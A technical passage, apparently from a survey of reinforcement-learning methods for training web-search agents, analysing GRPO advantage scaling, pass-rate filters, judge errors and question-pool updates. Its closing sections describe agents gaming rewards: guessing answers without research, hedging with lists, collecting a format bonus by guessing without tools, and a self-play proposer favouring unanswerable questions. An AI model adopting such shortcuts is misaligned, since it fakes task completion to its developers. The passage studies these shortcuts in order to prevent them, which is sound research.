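In a group of 16, a lone success has a weight of 3.75, about 3.9 times that of a success in a balanced group. For a group of size G, this ratio is √(G − 1), so it is 2.6 for groups of 8 and 7.9 for groups of 64. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success, but they also give a lone success more weight.

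Rufus-Air's pass-rate band, one to three successes in eight attempts, keeps many questions on which lone successes are common. If the true pass rate is one in eight, 12% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no success and 27% contain exactly one. A success on such a question has an average advantage of 2.28, compared with 0.94 on a question that the model solves half the time. However, the positive advantages in a group add up to 3.75 when one rollout succeeds and to 7.75 when half do. A hard question therefore changes the model less in total, but most of the positive change comes from the text of one or two rollouts.

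He, Yang and colleagues (2026) welcome this effect in *PRO-CUA*, where they train agents to operate websites from screenshots. At each point in a task, the agent proposes several next actions, and a judge model marks each one as acceptable or not without carrying it out. The researchers argue that subtracting the mean shrinks the advantages on easy steps to zero and gives a success on a hard step a disproportionately high one, which focuses training on what the agent finds difficult. The last column of the table supports them, since even without the division, a lone success gets 1.9 times the weight of a success in a balanced group.

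### The size of the reward gap cancels

The gap Δ appears in both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so it cancels. This is harmless when every reward is 0 or 1. But Rufus-Air's judge can give any score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for answers such as partly correct lists. Chang and colleagues report that the judge sometimes gives the same answer different scores.

Suppose all 16 rollouts fail, but the judge mistakenly gives one of them 0.1. After division by the group's standard deviation, that rollout has an advantage of 3.75, the same as if it had been the only one to solve the question. If another rollout in the group had solved the question, the rollout with 0.1 would have an advantage of only 0.13. The same grading error therefore produces an advantage 30 times as large when no rollout succeeds, and a filter that keeps hard questions makes such groups more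 common.

Other parts of Rufus-Air's reward also create small gaps between rollouts. A rollout that uses up its budget without giving an answer scores −0.1. If the other 15 rollouts give wrong answers and score 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives the unfinished rollout an advantage of −3.75 and each wrong answer +0.25, so the update makes all 15 wrong attempts slightly more likely. Malformed tool calls also reduce the reward, by up to half. If all 16 rollouts are correct but one made a single malformed call out of 25, and the reduction is proportional, that rollout scores 0.98 and the others score 1. Its advantage after the division is −3.75, the same as for a single wrong answer among 15 correct ones.

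Without the division, these advantages stay in proportion to the rewards. The stray 0.1 reward gives an advantage of 0.09, a tenth of what a real solution would get, and the correct rollout with one malformed call gets −0.02. Rufus-Air's software therefore only subtracts the mean, as does Dr. GRPO, a published variant of GRPO.

A developer could also keep the division but increase the tiny constant that some implementations add to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.1, the stray credit would have an advantage of 0.75 and a real lone solution would have 2.68, so the stray credit would count for 28% as much as the solution instead of the same amount.

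### Rufus-Air's paired run

Chang and colleagues compared two training runs that differed only in whether the software divided by the standard deviation. On held-out questions, the run without the division scored between 55.8 and 64.8, and the run with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7. The run without the division scored higher at every matching point in training.

This is direct evidence about a search agent trained on a band of hard questions, but it comes from a single pair of runs. Chang and colleagues used a validation set of 200 questions for their main run. If the paired runs used the same set, the gap of about six points is about 12 questions, and the sampling error of one score is about 3.5 points. Leading at every check adds limited confidence because the checks score successive versions of the same two models. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much of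 the gap is due to chance.

The comparison also does not show that judge noise caused the difference, because the KL penalty that Chang and colleagues used restrained the model less in the run that divided advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16 with rewards of both 0 and 1, that standard deviation is between 0.25 and 0.52, so dividing by it makes the advantages two to four times as large, but the KL penalty does not grow with them.

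This could partly explain why the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, rose faster in the run with the division without a matching gain on the held-out questions. In separate observations, entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without the KL penalty but only to 0.94 with it. A run that kept the division and used a penalty about three times as strong would help separate the effect of judge noise from that of a weaker penalty.

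Chang and colleagues report benchmark scores only for the agent trained without the division, so the paired result rests on the held-out questions alone.

He and colleagues trained the same agent with a strict judge, whose average reward was around 0.5, and with a lenient one, whose average was above 0.7. The two agents completed 36.8% and 36.6% of tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, up from 27.5% before training. This fits with subtracting the mean, which removes a judge's overall strictness. The experiments are limited evidence that judge errors matter little, because lone successes are probably much less common when half or more of the actions are acceptable than on questions solved one time in eight. The judges also gave only 0 or 1, so small partial credits could not arise.

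He et al. add that judge errors average out over many steps and updates. This is reasonable for random errors, but not for mistakes that a judge repeats. Web agent training also has fewer groups to average over. Rufus-Air's search stage trained on 32 groups per step for 40 steps, or 1,280 in all.

### The reward decides which groups count as uniform

WebSailor gives two tests for uniform groups. The formula for DUPO's objective counts correct answers, but in the text, DUPO removes groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0. Because format contributes 0.1 of the reward, the two tests match only when all the rollouts in an all-right or all-wrong group also get the same format score.

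The table shows four groups of eight rollouts. The "odd rollout" is the one whose reward differs from the other seven. Its advantage has a magnitude of 2.47, or 2.65 if the software divides by G rather than G − 1 when computing the standard deviation.

| Group of eight | Rewards | Advantage of the odd rollout | Kept by a test on total reward | Kept by a count of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
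| All wrong, one badly formatted | seven 0.1, one 0 | −2.47 | yes | no |
| All wrong, one well formatted | one 0.1, seven 0 | +2.47 | yes | no |
| All correct, one badly formatted | seven 1.0, one 0.9 | −2.47 | yes | no |
| One correct, all well formatted | one 1.0, seven 0.1 | +2.47 | yes | yes |

If the software filters groups by total reward, then in a group with no correct answer it reinforces formatting as strongly as it would reinforce solving the question. The effect is much weaker in a group that contains a correct answer. For example, if one of eight rollouts is correct, six are wrong but well formatted, and one is wrong and badly formatted, the badly formatted one gets −0.62 after scaling and the six well-formatted failures get −0.31 each.

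How often this matters depends on how many rollouts break the format. Chang and colleagues found that 98 to 100% of their model's answers already followed the required format at the start of their programming stage. That is a different task, but it gives a rough scale. Suppose 2% of rollouts break the format, and breaking it does not affect whether the answer is correct. On a question with a true pass rate of 5%, 66% of groups of eight contain only wrong answers, and about 15% of those contain a format error. The rollouts would therefore differ only in format in about 10% of all groups, while 34% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers. A test on total reward would keep both kinds, and nearly a quarter of the groups it kept would train the model only on formatting. On a question the model solves one time in eight, that share would be about 7%.

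Well-formatted wrong answers can be useful early in training, because the grader can only score an answer it can find. But WebSailor had already learned the format by imitation before reinforcement learning began. A developer can avoid confusing good format with correct answers by testing the answer scores separately, as DUPO's formula does.

#### Word overlap

Gao and colleagues multiply a format reward by an F1 score to train their smaller ASearcher agents. F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer. A wrong answer that shares no words with the reference therefore scores 0 however well it is formatted, so format errors alone cannot give a group of such answers mixed rewards. Rewards can still differ among wrong answers that share some words with the reference,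 because their F1 scores vary.

F1 can score a wrong answer higher than a correct one. Suppose the reference answer is "Charles Emmanuel III". "Charles III" is a different king but scores 0.8, because both its words are in the reference and it misses only one of the reference's words. "Charles Emmanuel III, King of Sardinia" is correct but scores only 0.67, because half its words are not in the reference. If seven rollouts gave the wrong answer and one gave the correct one, GRPO would assign the correct rollout an advantage of −2.47, making that answer less likely.

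Test scores confirm that wrong answers often receive credit. Gao and colleagues evaluated Search-R1, an earlier search agent with 7 billion parameters, on Natural Questions. Its average F1 score was 58.7, while an LLM judge accepted 49.9% of its answers. Even if every accepted answer had scored 100, the rejected ones would have to account for the remaining 8.8 points, so they must have averaged at least about 18 out of 100.

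Because of this credit, the filter on identical rewards should remove far fewer groups for the smaller agents than for the largest one, which is trained with an LLM judge. Gao and colleagues do not report what share of groups it removed in either case.

Giving partial credit through F1 also gives the model something to learn from on questions it never solves, because an answer with the right surname may be closer to the truth than one that shares no words with the correct answer. Dividing by the standard deviation limits this benefit, because an F1 of 0.1 alongside seven zeros then counts as much as a perfect answer alongside seven zeros.

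#### Failed tools and broken rules

A tool failure can also turn a uniform group into a mixed one. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are correct and the eighth loses its connection. If the software scores the lost rollout 0, its advantage is −2.47, and the update discourages the searches the agent made before the connection failed. In Rufus-Air's programming-agent stage, Chang and colleagues marked such attempts as aborted and removed them from the group before computing advantages. The other seven rollouts then form a uniform group and have no effect on the update. The same rule would suit web agents, whose search services can also fail, but the developer must be able to tell a failed service from an agent that wasted its time.

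Yoon and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to any HybridResearcher rollout that calls a tool that does not exist, gives malformed arguments, repeats the same queries too often or ends without a valid answer. A wrong answer also scores 0, so all rollouts in a group of failures get the same reward, however many rules they broke. Removing these rules lowered average accuracy from 27.2% to 25.6% and raised the average number of tool calls per question from 55 to 76. The rules also end bad rollouts early, so the accuracy difference cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

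### Following one lucky guess through DUPO

For example, a model might answer a question correctly one time in eight. In a group of eight rollouts, one searches twice, finds nothing useful and guesses correctly, while the other seven search for longer and fail. WebSailor's reward gives the guess 1.0 and each failure 0.1, so their advantages are 2.47 and −0.35.

The update makes every query and sentence in the guessing rollout more likely and the longer searches less likely. The guess has 2.6 times the weight of a success in a group where half the rollouts are correct. A wrong answer that the judge accepted would have the same weight, because it would also receive the full reward. Dropping the division would lower the ratio to 1.75, but a wrongly accepted answer would still count as much as a real solution.

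A rollout's length also affects its weight. DUPO averages over all the tokens the model wrote in the group. If the guess contains 1,000 tokens and each failure 3,000, the guess has about a third of the influence that a successful rollout of 3,000 tokens would have. Rufus-Air and ASearcher instead average over each rollout's own tokens first, so a short guess has the same total influence as a long investigation, and each of its tokens counts for more. Chang and colleagues kept this per-rollout average because their rollouts are 30,000 to 100,000 tokens long, and the longest would otherwise dominate the update.

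In the earlier example of 64 questions with 34 mixed groups, DUPO then makes 30 copies, and the group containing the guess has a 59% chance of being copied at least once. If the group is copied once, the guess's combined weight is 4.95, which is 5.3 times that of a success in a balanced group that appears once. If it is copied twice, the ratio is 7.9.

Because DUPO copies mixed groups regardless of their pass rate, the ratio stays at 2.6 on average. But copying makes the influence of any one mistake less predictable, and the update has 33 other groups to offset that mistake, compared with 63 in DAPO.

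### How often a lone success is a mistake

Filtering for hard questions raises both the weight of each success and the share of successes that are grading errors. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers, then 2% of accepted answers are wrong on a question that the model really solves half the time. On a question that it really solves one time in eight, 12% are wrong, because there are more wrong answers to accept and fewer right ones. The same share applies to lone successes, so about one in eight of them on the harder question would be a grading error.

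Yoon and colleagues found that a single verdict from their judge disagreed with the majority of five votes in 8.2% of cases. The rate was 12.2% for tasks in which the agent had to use something it found on the web to query a database, and 1.2% for tasks in the opposite order. These figures count answers wrongly rejected as well as wrongly accepted, and they compare a verdict with the judge's own majority instead of the truth. Even so, they show that the 2% assumed here is not extreme, and that the error rate depends heavily on the type of question.

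Training with the majority vote raised HybridResearcher's average accuracy from 25.2% to 27.2%, or about 19 more correct answers in 960 attempts (120 questions with eight attempts each). This result shows that judge errors can matter, but it does not test the division by the standard deviation, because Yoon and colleagues trained with CISPO instead of GRPO.

They also found that rewards differed within 71% of groups when they trained on their filtered tasks, compared with 38% on the full pool. Grading mistakes can also make rewards differ within a group, so the increase does not show how many more groups taught the agent something useful.

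Lone successes get the most weight, so a developer could check them more carefully than other answers. Judging every rollout in a group of 16 five times takes 80 verdicts. For a question solved one time in eight, judging each rollout once and each lone success four more times would take about 17 verdicts on average. This would catch many of the judge's random mistakes on lone successes, but it would miss correct answers that the judge wrongly rejected and mistakes that the judge makes every time.

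## Updating the question pool and reusing rejected questions

A question's pass rate can change as training changes the policy. If it rises from 70% to 95%, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures falls from 94% to 34%. If another question's pass rate rises from 1% to 10%, that chance rises from 8% to 57%. A filter that runs only once, before training, would usually keep the first question and reject the second.

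Some developers therefore change the question pool during training. Others keep the rejected questions and give the model a different kind of feedback on them, since GRPO provides none for these questions.

### Refreshing the pool in the background

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a first filter that removes the questions that the policy always or never solves. During training, software then monitors the latest rollouts and flags questions that have become too easy. A separate process runs saved copies of the improving policy on the entire original set, including the questions that the first filter rejected, and adds to a backup pool those that have become moderately difficult. When training reaches a certain number of steps, or the average reward stops rising, the software removes the mastered questions and adds new ones from the backup pool.

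This avoids delaying the updates, but the background rollouts still use processor time and incur search fees. Attempting each of 10,000 questions eight times would take 80,000 rollouts, compared with about 51,000 in WebSailor's whole training run. Re-testing only the questions that the policy had never solved could reduce the number of rollouts.

Re-testing also gives faulty questions more chances to enter the pool. If the judge wrongly accepts 2% of answers, a question with a wrong reference answer has a 15% chance of entering the pool after one round of eight attempts and a 48% chance after four rounds. A developer could require two successes before readmitting a question, or have a model compare the reference answer with the policy's most common alternative, as Reflection's engineers did for Beam.

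Questions that have only just become solvable tend to produce a single success among several attempts. The Tongyi team limits the weight of these successes by subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, as Rufus-Air's software does.

The team credits the refreshed pool with the steady rise in reward during training, but it reports no run with a fixed pool for comparison. The reward curve is also hard to interpret on its own because each refresh replaces solved questions with harder ones, which lowers the average reward even if the policy is improving.

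In one experiment, the team trained versions of the agent with context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens. It used the 64,000-token version to choose the questions for all three, so the pool did not match the two smaller versions. All three improved, but the smaller two reached lower rewards because some questions required more context than they had. The 32,000-token version also wrote shorter and shorter rollouts, and the team concludes that the hard pool pushed it towards more efficient solutions. Guessing could produce the same pattern. If proper research on a question takes more than 32,000 tokens, the agent can earn a reward only by finding a faster route, recalling the answer or guessing it, and the update reinforces all three.

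### Using the training rollouts as the test

A developer can avoid background rollouts by judging each question from its training rollouts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, does this for mathematics problems. After each pass through the training set, it removes every problem that the model solved in all or none of its eight attempts. It then returns each removed hard problem with a probability of 10%, because the model may since have learned to solve it, and each removed easy problem with a probability of 1%, because the model may forget how.

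Wang and colleagues report that about 90% of the training samples then provide a useful signal. They consider this more efficient than DAPO's sampling, which needs many more rollouts to fill a batch with mixed groups. They do not report a run without the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed to the model's accuracy.

The rule relies on a single group of eight attempts. A sound problem with a true pass rate of 10% fails all eight 43% of the time, and after that has a 27% chance of returning at least once over the next three passes. A problem with a pass rate of 80% succeeds on all eight 17% of the time and then almost never returns. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Act Only When It Pays* that reasoning problems that gave no useful signal in one pass through the data were likely to give none in the next few passes either, which provides some support for re-testing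 rarely.

This method does not transfer easily to web agents, because many finish training before seeing every question once. Rufus-Air's search stage trained on 1,280 groups from a pool of about 2,200 questions, so a rule that applies after each full pass would never have taken effect.

Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, which covers mathematics, science and puzzles, filters problems at each step and so does not need full passes. Chang and colleagues sample 1,024 problems per step, four times the 256 they need, and keep only those whose average reward is above 0 and no higher than 0.8. The limits stay fixed, so problems the policy could not solve earlier enter this range as it improves. Because a stronger model checked the problems earlier, repeated failures are less likely to come from faulty problems.

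Oversampling would take a lot of compute for a web agent. Based on figures from the OffSeeker trial, a group of eight search rollouts takes 10 to 15 processor-minutes, so 1,024 groups would take between 170 and 256 processor-hours per step. Rufus-Air uses groups of 16, which would roughly double that.

The upper limit of 0.8 also excludes mixed groups with 13 to 15 correct rollouts out of 16. Chang and colleagues describe the gradient from nearly solved groups as negligible. If the software only subtracts the mean, the positive advantages in a group with 15 successes add up to 0.94, compared with 4 in a balanced group. This is small, but the model would learn from these groups to avoid its occasional mistakes on questions it can usually solve.

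In the programming stage, Chang and colleagues kept problems that the policy had never solved and did not repeat the difficulty filter during training. This was feasible partly because they ran 64 rollouts per problem. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 64 rollouts has a 47% chance of including both passes and failures, compared with 8% for a group of eight.

### ASearcher's second stage

Gao and colleagues updated the pool once, by hand, when training the 32-billion-parameter version of ASearcher. The first stage of reinforcement learning used questions of varying difficulty, including some that the agent could solve with a few tool calls. The second stage continued training that model on only the questions that took at least five tool calls to solve. The table gives the agent's average accuracy over four attempts and the share of questions it solved in at least one of them.

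| Benchmark | Average, stage one | Average, stage two | Solved at least once, stage one | Solved at least once, stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 52.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 | 74.7 |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 42.1 | 51.1 | 68.0 | 75.0 |
| Frames | 70.9 | 74.5 | 84.0 | 85.5 |

The second stage accounts for about two fifths of the total gain from reinforcement learning on GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch. Gao and colleagues also found that the words "doc" and "mention" became more frequent in the agent's output during this stage. They take these words as signs that the agent is referring to outside information.

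These gains may not come from the filter, because the second model also received more training. If the first model was still improving when the stage ended, more steps on the same questions would have raised its scores too. Separating the two effects would require continuing from the first model on the unfiltered questions for the same number of steps, and Gao and colleagues report no such run. The test sets are also small, so the gains on GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch amount to about six and nine questions. A later version of the paper, *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, gives the final GAIA score as 58.1 instead of 58.7.

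How the filter counts tool calls determines which shortcuts it removes. Suppose an agent solves a question four times, three times with ten tool calls and once by guessing after a single search. A filter based on the average number of calls, 7.75, would keep the question, and training could still reward the guess. A filter based on the fewest calls in any successful attempt would remove the question. This stricter rule would exclude more lucky guesses, but it would also remove good questions on which the agent was lucky once.

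### Feedback for groups with identical rewards

The methods so far treat uniform groups as wasted and try to avoid producing them. Le and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Prompt Left Behind* that the verdicts in such groups are still informative. Their method, RL-ZVP, uses ordinary GRPO for mixed groups, rewards the rollouts when all are correct, and penalizes them when all are wrong.

The size of each token's reward or penalty depends on the entropy of the model's choice. In a correct group, the tokens the model was least certain about receive the largest rewards. In a wrong group, the tokens it was most confident about receive the largest penalties, which leaves it freer to vary its uncertain choices. Without this weighting, every token in the group, including punctuation and routine phrases, would receive the same signal.

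In *No Prompt Left Behind*, RL-ZVP improved accuracy in mathematics by up to 8.61 points over GRPO, in tests of two models (1.7 and 8 billion parameters) on six sets of problems. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) later found much smaller gains when it added RL-ZVP to a version of GRPO with a replay buffer, which stores earlier questions for reuse. Models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters gained 0.1 to 0.3 points on tests with text, images and video. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models and tests were different. A plausible explanation for the smaller gains is that replaying questions had already provided most of the improvement RL-ZVP could add.

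RL-ZVP would also penalize every rollout on a question with a wrong reference answer, including those in which the web agent found the right answer by careful research. Under GRPO, such a question usually has no effect on training.

Groups that are entirely correct pose a similar problem. If the policy always answers a question from memory, GRPO leaves that behaviour alone, while RL-ZVP reinforces it. Using RL-ZVP on a web agent would therefore require a stricter closed-book test and better-checked reference answers than dropping uniform groups would. Penalizing only the groups that failed on questions another model had solved would also reduce the damage.

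Other methods change the feedback in different ways. LENS, which *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* also describes, penalizes a wrong answer more when the model was more confident in it. *EP-GRPO* (2026) adds a token-level signal that still works when all the rewards in a group are equal, so it needs no extra rollouts. Like RL-ZVP, both depend on the judge's verdicts being correct.

*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, based on each question's history. A higher temperature can help the model find a solution it would otherwise miss. On a question the model always solves, however, the extra randomness may produce a mix of correct and incorrect answers only by causing mistakes the model would not normally make.

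A developer can also give hard questions more weight in training. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested this for questions with low or zero success rates and found that it particularly helped models trained from scratch. Most web agents start from a model that already reasons well and has often learned to search by imitation, so they may benefit less.

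### Salvage-DS: supervised correction for rejected groups

Penalizing a failed rollout does not show the model what it should have done. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Salvage-DS, a method that teaches the model the correct action directly whenever a group of rollouts is unsuitable for GRPO. The researchers used it at Microsoft to train models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to operate websites by clicking, typing and scrolling.

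#### What a group contains

In this method, a group is eight proposals for the next action at a single point in a task, rather than eight complete attempts. The software compares each proposal with an action from a successful run, without opening a browser. An exact match scores 1.0, an essentially correct action 0.7, the right type of action with a wrong key detail 0.3, and anything else 0. For example, clicking the wrong button when the correct action was to click a different one scores 0.3.

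Liu and colleagues chose the training points by comparing successful runs with failed or roundabout runs of the same task. They looked for the last moment when both runs had reached a similar page but took different actions. In one example, both runs reached a sign-in panel while trying to edit a submitted job application. The successful run activated the sign-in control, and the other scrolled away. This method produced about 4,500 training points, most of them decisions that the model tended to get wrong.

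#### Two gates and an anchor

A group qualifies for GRPO only if the standard deviation of its rewards is at least 0.10 and its best reward is at least 0.55, which means that at least one proposal was essentially correct.

The second test is meant to reject groups in which GRPO would reward a mistake. If seven proposals click the wrong element and earn 0.3, and the eighth is invalid and earns 0, the standard deviation is 0.106 and the group passes the first test. GRPO would give each of the seven wrong clicks an advantage of +0.35. Salvage-DS rejects the group because no proposal reaches 0.55.

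Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained Nemotron-Cascade on programming. Giving a reward of −1 to answers that switched between languages made the model worse at programming. They suspect that when every rollout in a group was wrong or mixed languages, the penalty encouraged wrong answers written in a single language.

The software keeps sampling until 64 groups have passed both tests. It also saves up to 64 rejected groups and trains the model to reproduce the correct action at those points. This supervised term, which Liu and colleagues call the salvage anchor, has a weight of 0.1 and covers only the words that specify the action, not the reasoning of the stronger model that produced the successful run. The objective also includes a KL penalty.

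The anchor corrects hard cases much more strongly than easy ones because its push on the model's score for a correct token is proportional to one minus the token's current probability. This factor is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 5% and 0.05 for one with a probability of 95%, so the anchor only slightly reinforces actions the model has already mastered.

#### How the rejected groups changed

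Liu and colleagues kept the same pool throughout training, so their records show how its difficulty changed as the policy improved. With the smaller model, the share of groups rejected for too little variation in reward rose from about 32% to 44%, mainly because the model had mastered more of the training points. The share rejected because no proposal was good enough fell from about 31% to 21%. If these shares do not overlap, the total rejected hardly changed, from 63% to 65%, and the software would have needed about 170 to 180 groups to obtain 64 usable ones. Generating that many is practical when a rollout is a single proposed action, but not when it is a long search on the live web.

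#### What the ablations show

Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on three sets of tasks on live websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three evaluations. The DAPO variant uses the same training points and rewards but omits both the anchor and the test for a correct proposal.

| Training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
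|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82.65 | 59.44 | 55.39 |
| Full method | 86.39 | 66.44 | 57.74 |
| Without selected training points | 84.41 | 60.78 | 52.99 |
| Without the anchor | 84.69 | 60.56 | 56.71 |
| DAPO | 84.92 | 62.67 | 54.74 |

The anchor made the largest difference on Online-Mind2Web, where reinforcement learning added 7.0 points with it and 1.1 without it. On the other two benchmarks, removing the anchor lowered the score by 1.7 and 1.0 points, which is close to the variation expected from a few hundred tasks with three attempts each. Each row also seems to come from a single training run.

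These results provide little evidence that the test for a correct proposal helps on its own. The version without the anchor still uses this test, while the DAPO variant does not. The DAPO variant scored slightly higher on WebVoyager, 2.1 points higher on Online-Mind2Web and 2.0 points lower on WebTailBench. The comparison is imperfect because the two also limit updates somewhat differently. The table best supports the combination of rejecting groups that fail the test and then correcting them.

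Choosing which steps to train on mattered about as much as the anchor. Training on every step, without first identifying critical decisions, lowered scores by 2.0 to 5.7 points and left the model below its starting score on WebTailBench.

The anchor needs a known correct action at every step, but developers of question-answering agents usually have only the final answer. A stronger model's successful rollout could supply the actions, but not for questions that no available model can solve. Liu and colleagues also point out that their rewards do not account for valid actions that differ from the recorded one. Many search queries can lead to the same page, so a research agent that had to copy one particular query would often be corrected unnecessarily.

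### Changing questions to fit the policy

A developer can also change the question instead of the feedback, for example by adding a hint. If a hint raises the pass rate from 1% to 30%, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both passes and failures rises from 8% to 94%. In the question about the strategy game's engine, the hint might name Spark's creator. The agent would still have to find the game and then the engine.

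*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* takes a related approach for groups in which every answer is wrong. It puts a stronger model's help into the prompt, whereas RL-ZVP, LENS and similar methods leave the prompt unchanged. Its experiments show a risk of training directly on a teacher's output. In a variant that included the teacher's targets in the training objective, the smaller model's score on text tasks fell from 25.2 before training to 23.2 after.

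*LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues) takes a failed rollout on a question that the model never solves and revises it, using the reference answer as a guide, so that the model can learn from where its reasoning went wrong.

Hints introduce three problems for web agents. First, the model practises on an easier question than the one it must eventually answer, so developers need to shorten or withdraw the hints as it improves. Second, a hint can remove the need for research. If it names the game, for example, the model may remember the engine, so the closed-book test has to include the hint. Third, a hint written from a wrong reference answer can lead the agent to that answer. An otherwise harmless faulty question can then produce a mixed group that rewards the wrong answer.

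*Search Self-play* (2025) creates new questions throughout training by using one language model as both proposer and solver. The proposer searches the web and writes a question with a known answer, and the solver tries to answer it by searching. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns more when the solver fails. As the solver improves, the proposer has to write harder questions to keep earning rewards.

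Without a further check, the proposer could get the highest reward by writing questions that have no answer or are stored with the wrong one. The software therefore gives a model the documents the proposer found and tests whether it can work out the stored answer from them. Questions that fail this check are not used in training.

This arrangement discourages some shortcuts. If the solver has memorized an answer, it will usually succeed and the proposer will get little reward. There is therefore less need to keep re-testing questions as SAAS does. New questions are also unlikely to appear on the web with their answers.

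The proposer can still earn a high reward for ambiguous questions. Such a question passes the check if the proposer's documents support the stored answer, but a solver that finds a different valid answer fails, which raises the proposer's reward.

The proposer also earns the maximum reward for questions the solver never answers correctly. The solver learns nothing from these questions, because all its attempts receive the same reward and produce no update. A developer could instead reward the proposer most when the solver succeeds about half the time. This would remove the incentive to write impossible questions, but an ambiguous question with two equally good answers would then earn the highest reward.

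## Which shortcuts the filters suppress and which they hide

A shortcut is a way of earning reward without doing the research a question was meant to require. For example, an agent may recall the answer, guess it from a search snippet, or list several candidates so that the judge might accept one. Pass-rate bands and dynamic sampling use only the number of successful rollouts in a group, so they don't detect shortcuts directly. Their effect on a shortcut depends on how many rollouts use it and whether it earns reward.

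### How a group's outcome affects a shortcut

The table shows how GRPO treats a shortcut in a group of eight rollouts when a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The entries are derived from the advantage formula, not from experiments.

| What happens in the group | Advantage of a rollout that takes the shortcut | Effect on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| All eight take it and are correct | 0 | none |
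| Four take it, four do the research, and all are correct | 0 | none |
| One takes it and is the only one to be correct | +2.47 | strong encouragement |
| One takes it and is the only one to be wrong | −2.47 | strong discouragement |
| Four take it and are wrong, and two of the other four are correct | −0.54 | discouragement |
| All eight invent an answer and are wrong | 0 | none |

If all eight rollouts answer correctly from memory, the software drops the group and the model keeps the habit. The same happens if four recall the answer and four find it by careful research, because both kinds of rollout earn a reward of 1 and the update does not favour the research.

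GRPO reinforces a shortcut such as guessing most strongly while it is rare, because a lone success in a group gets the most weight. As guessing spreads through the group, each successful guess gets less weight, and dynamic sampling drops the group once all eight rollouts succeed. Training therefore stops reinforcing the shortcut on that question only after every rollout uses it.

Training on other questions can still weaken the habit, because all questions train the same model. Suppose that, of eight rollouts on one question, four answer wrongly after one search, while two of the other four succeed after ten searches each. The advantages of the four quick answers add up to −2.16 and those of the four longer attempts to +2.16, so the update discourages quick answers. This is a good reason to choose hard questions, provided that research sometimes succeeds on them where the shortcut fails.

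If no rollout in a group succeeds, the update treats an invented answer and an honest "I don't know" alike. Admitting ignorance earns 0, the lowest reward in this scheme, so its advantage can never be positive. If some rollouts succeed, its advantage is negative, for example −0.35 when one other rollout guesses correctly.

### Answers from memory and after one search

Closed-book tests and upper limits on pass rates remove many questions before a shortcut can spread in this way. The most direct evidence that such selection helps comes from question design. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) describes search questions with several controls against shortcuts, such as choosing obscure subjects and blurring details. As its developers removed the controls one after another, testing each version on 3,000 questions, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0% and the number of search steps agents took to reach the answer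 fell from 16.1 to about 4.5.

The easier questions were also worse for training. With matched training settings, the agent scored 61.9 on BrowseComp with all the controls, and 58.1 and 54.9 with two of the weaker versions. If the test covered all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, the largest gap is about 89 questions, well beyond sampling error. But the controls make questions harder in general as well as harder to answer by a shortcut, so the comparison does not show which effect matters. A pass-rate filter would also have removed part of the easier set, because at a pass rate of 92%, about half of all groups of eight attempts are entirely correct.

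Pass-rate filters often keep questions that have only a few plausible answers. A model that guesses among four candidates is right 25% of the time, and such a question falls inside Rufus-Air's band 79% of the time. Eight closed-book attempts would remove it in nine cases out of ten. For mathematics and science, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing yes/no and multiple-choice questions, as well as those whose answers are unusually common across the whole pool, such as 0, 1 or π. It warns that a model trained on guessable questions can learn to guess in its reasoning instead of working the answer out.

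A web agent can also use one search to find a short list of possible answers and then guess. If a question asks which director of a film series once studied law, the model may not know the directors' names without tools, so the question passes the closed-book test. After one search, it has four names to guess from. ASearcher's rule on the minimum number of searches would remove this question if the model guessed correctly during screening.

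### Shortcuts that called for a change in the reward

Removing questions does not stop shortcuts that work on any question, such as hedging by listing several answers. In Beam's web search training, an answer that does not match the reference exactly earns nothing if it is longer than 150 characters or 4.5 times the length of the reference, whichever is greater. A judge compares the remaining answers with the reference, using examples of how to reject hedged ones. If the reference has 20 characters, a list of six names that long still fits the limit, so the judge has to catch short lists.

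Rufus-Air shows more clearly that filtering questions is not enough. Chang and colleagues removed questions that the policy could answer without tools and those that it always or never solved. But an early version of the reward included a bonus for giving a final answer in the required box, and they report that the policy learned to collect it by guessing without using tools. A closed-book test could not have prevented this, because the bonus did not depend on the guess being right.

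How much such a bonus encourages guessing depends on how often research ends without an answer. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and 30% of research attempts run out of budget before giving an answer. A guess that is never right still earns 0.10. Research earns 0.07 plus its chance of success, so guessing earns more on any question where that chance is below 3%. With a bonus of 0.3, the threshold rises to 9%. Filtering for hard questions makes this worse, because a band with a low upper limit lets in some questions that the agent can almost never solve.

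Chang and colleagues removed the bonus and allowed a positive reward only for rollouts with at least two successful tool calls. The judge also grades only rollouts that give an explicit final answer.

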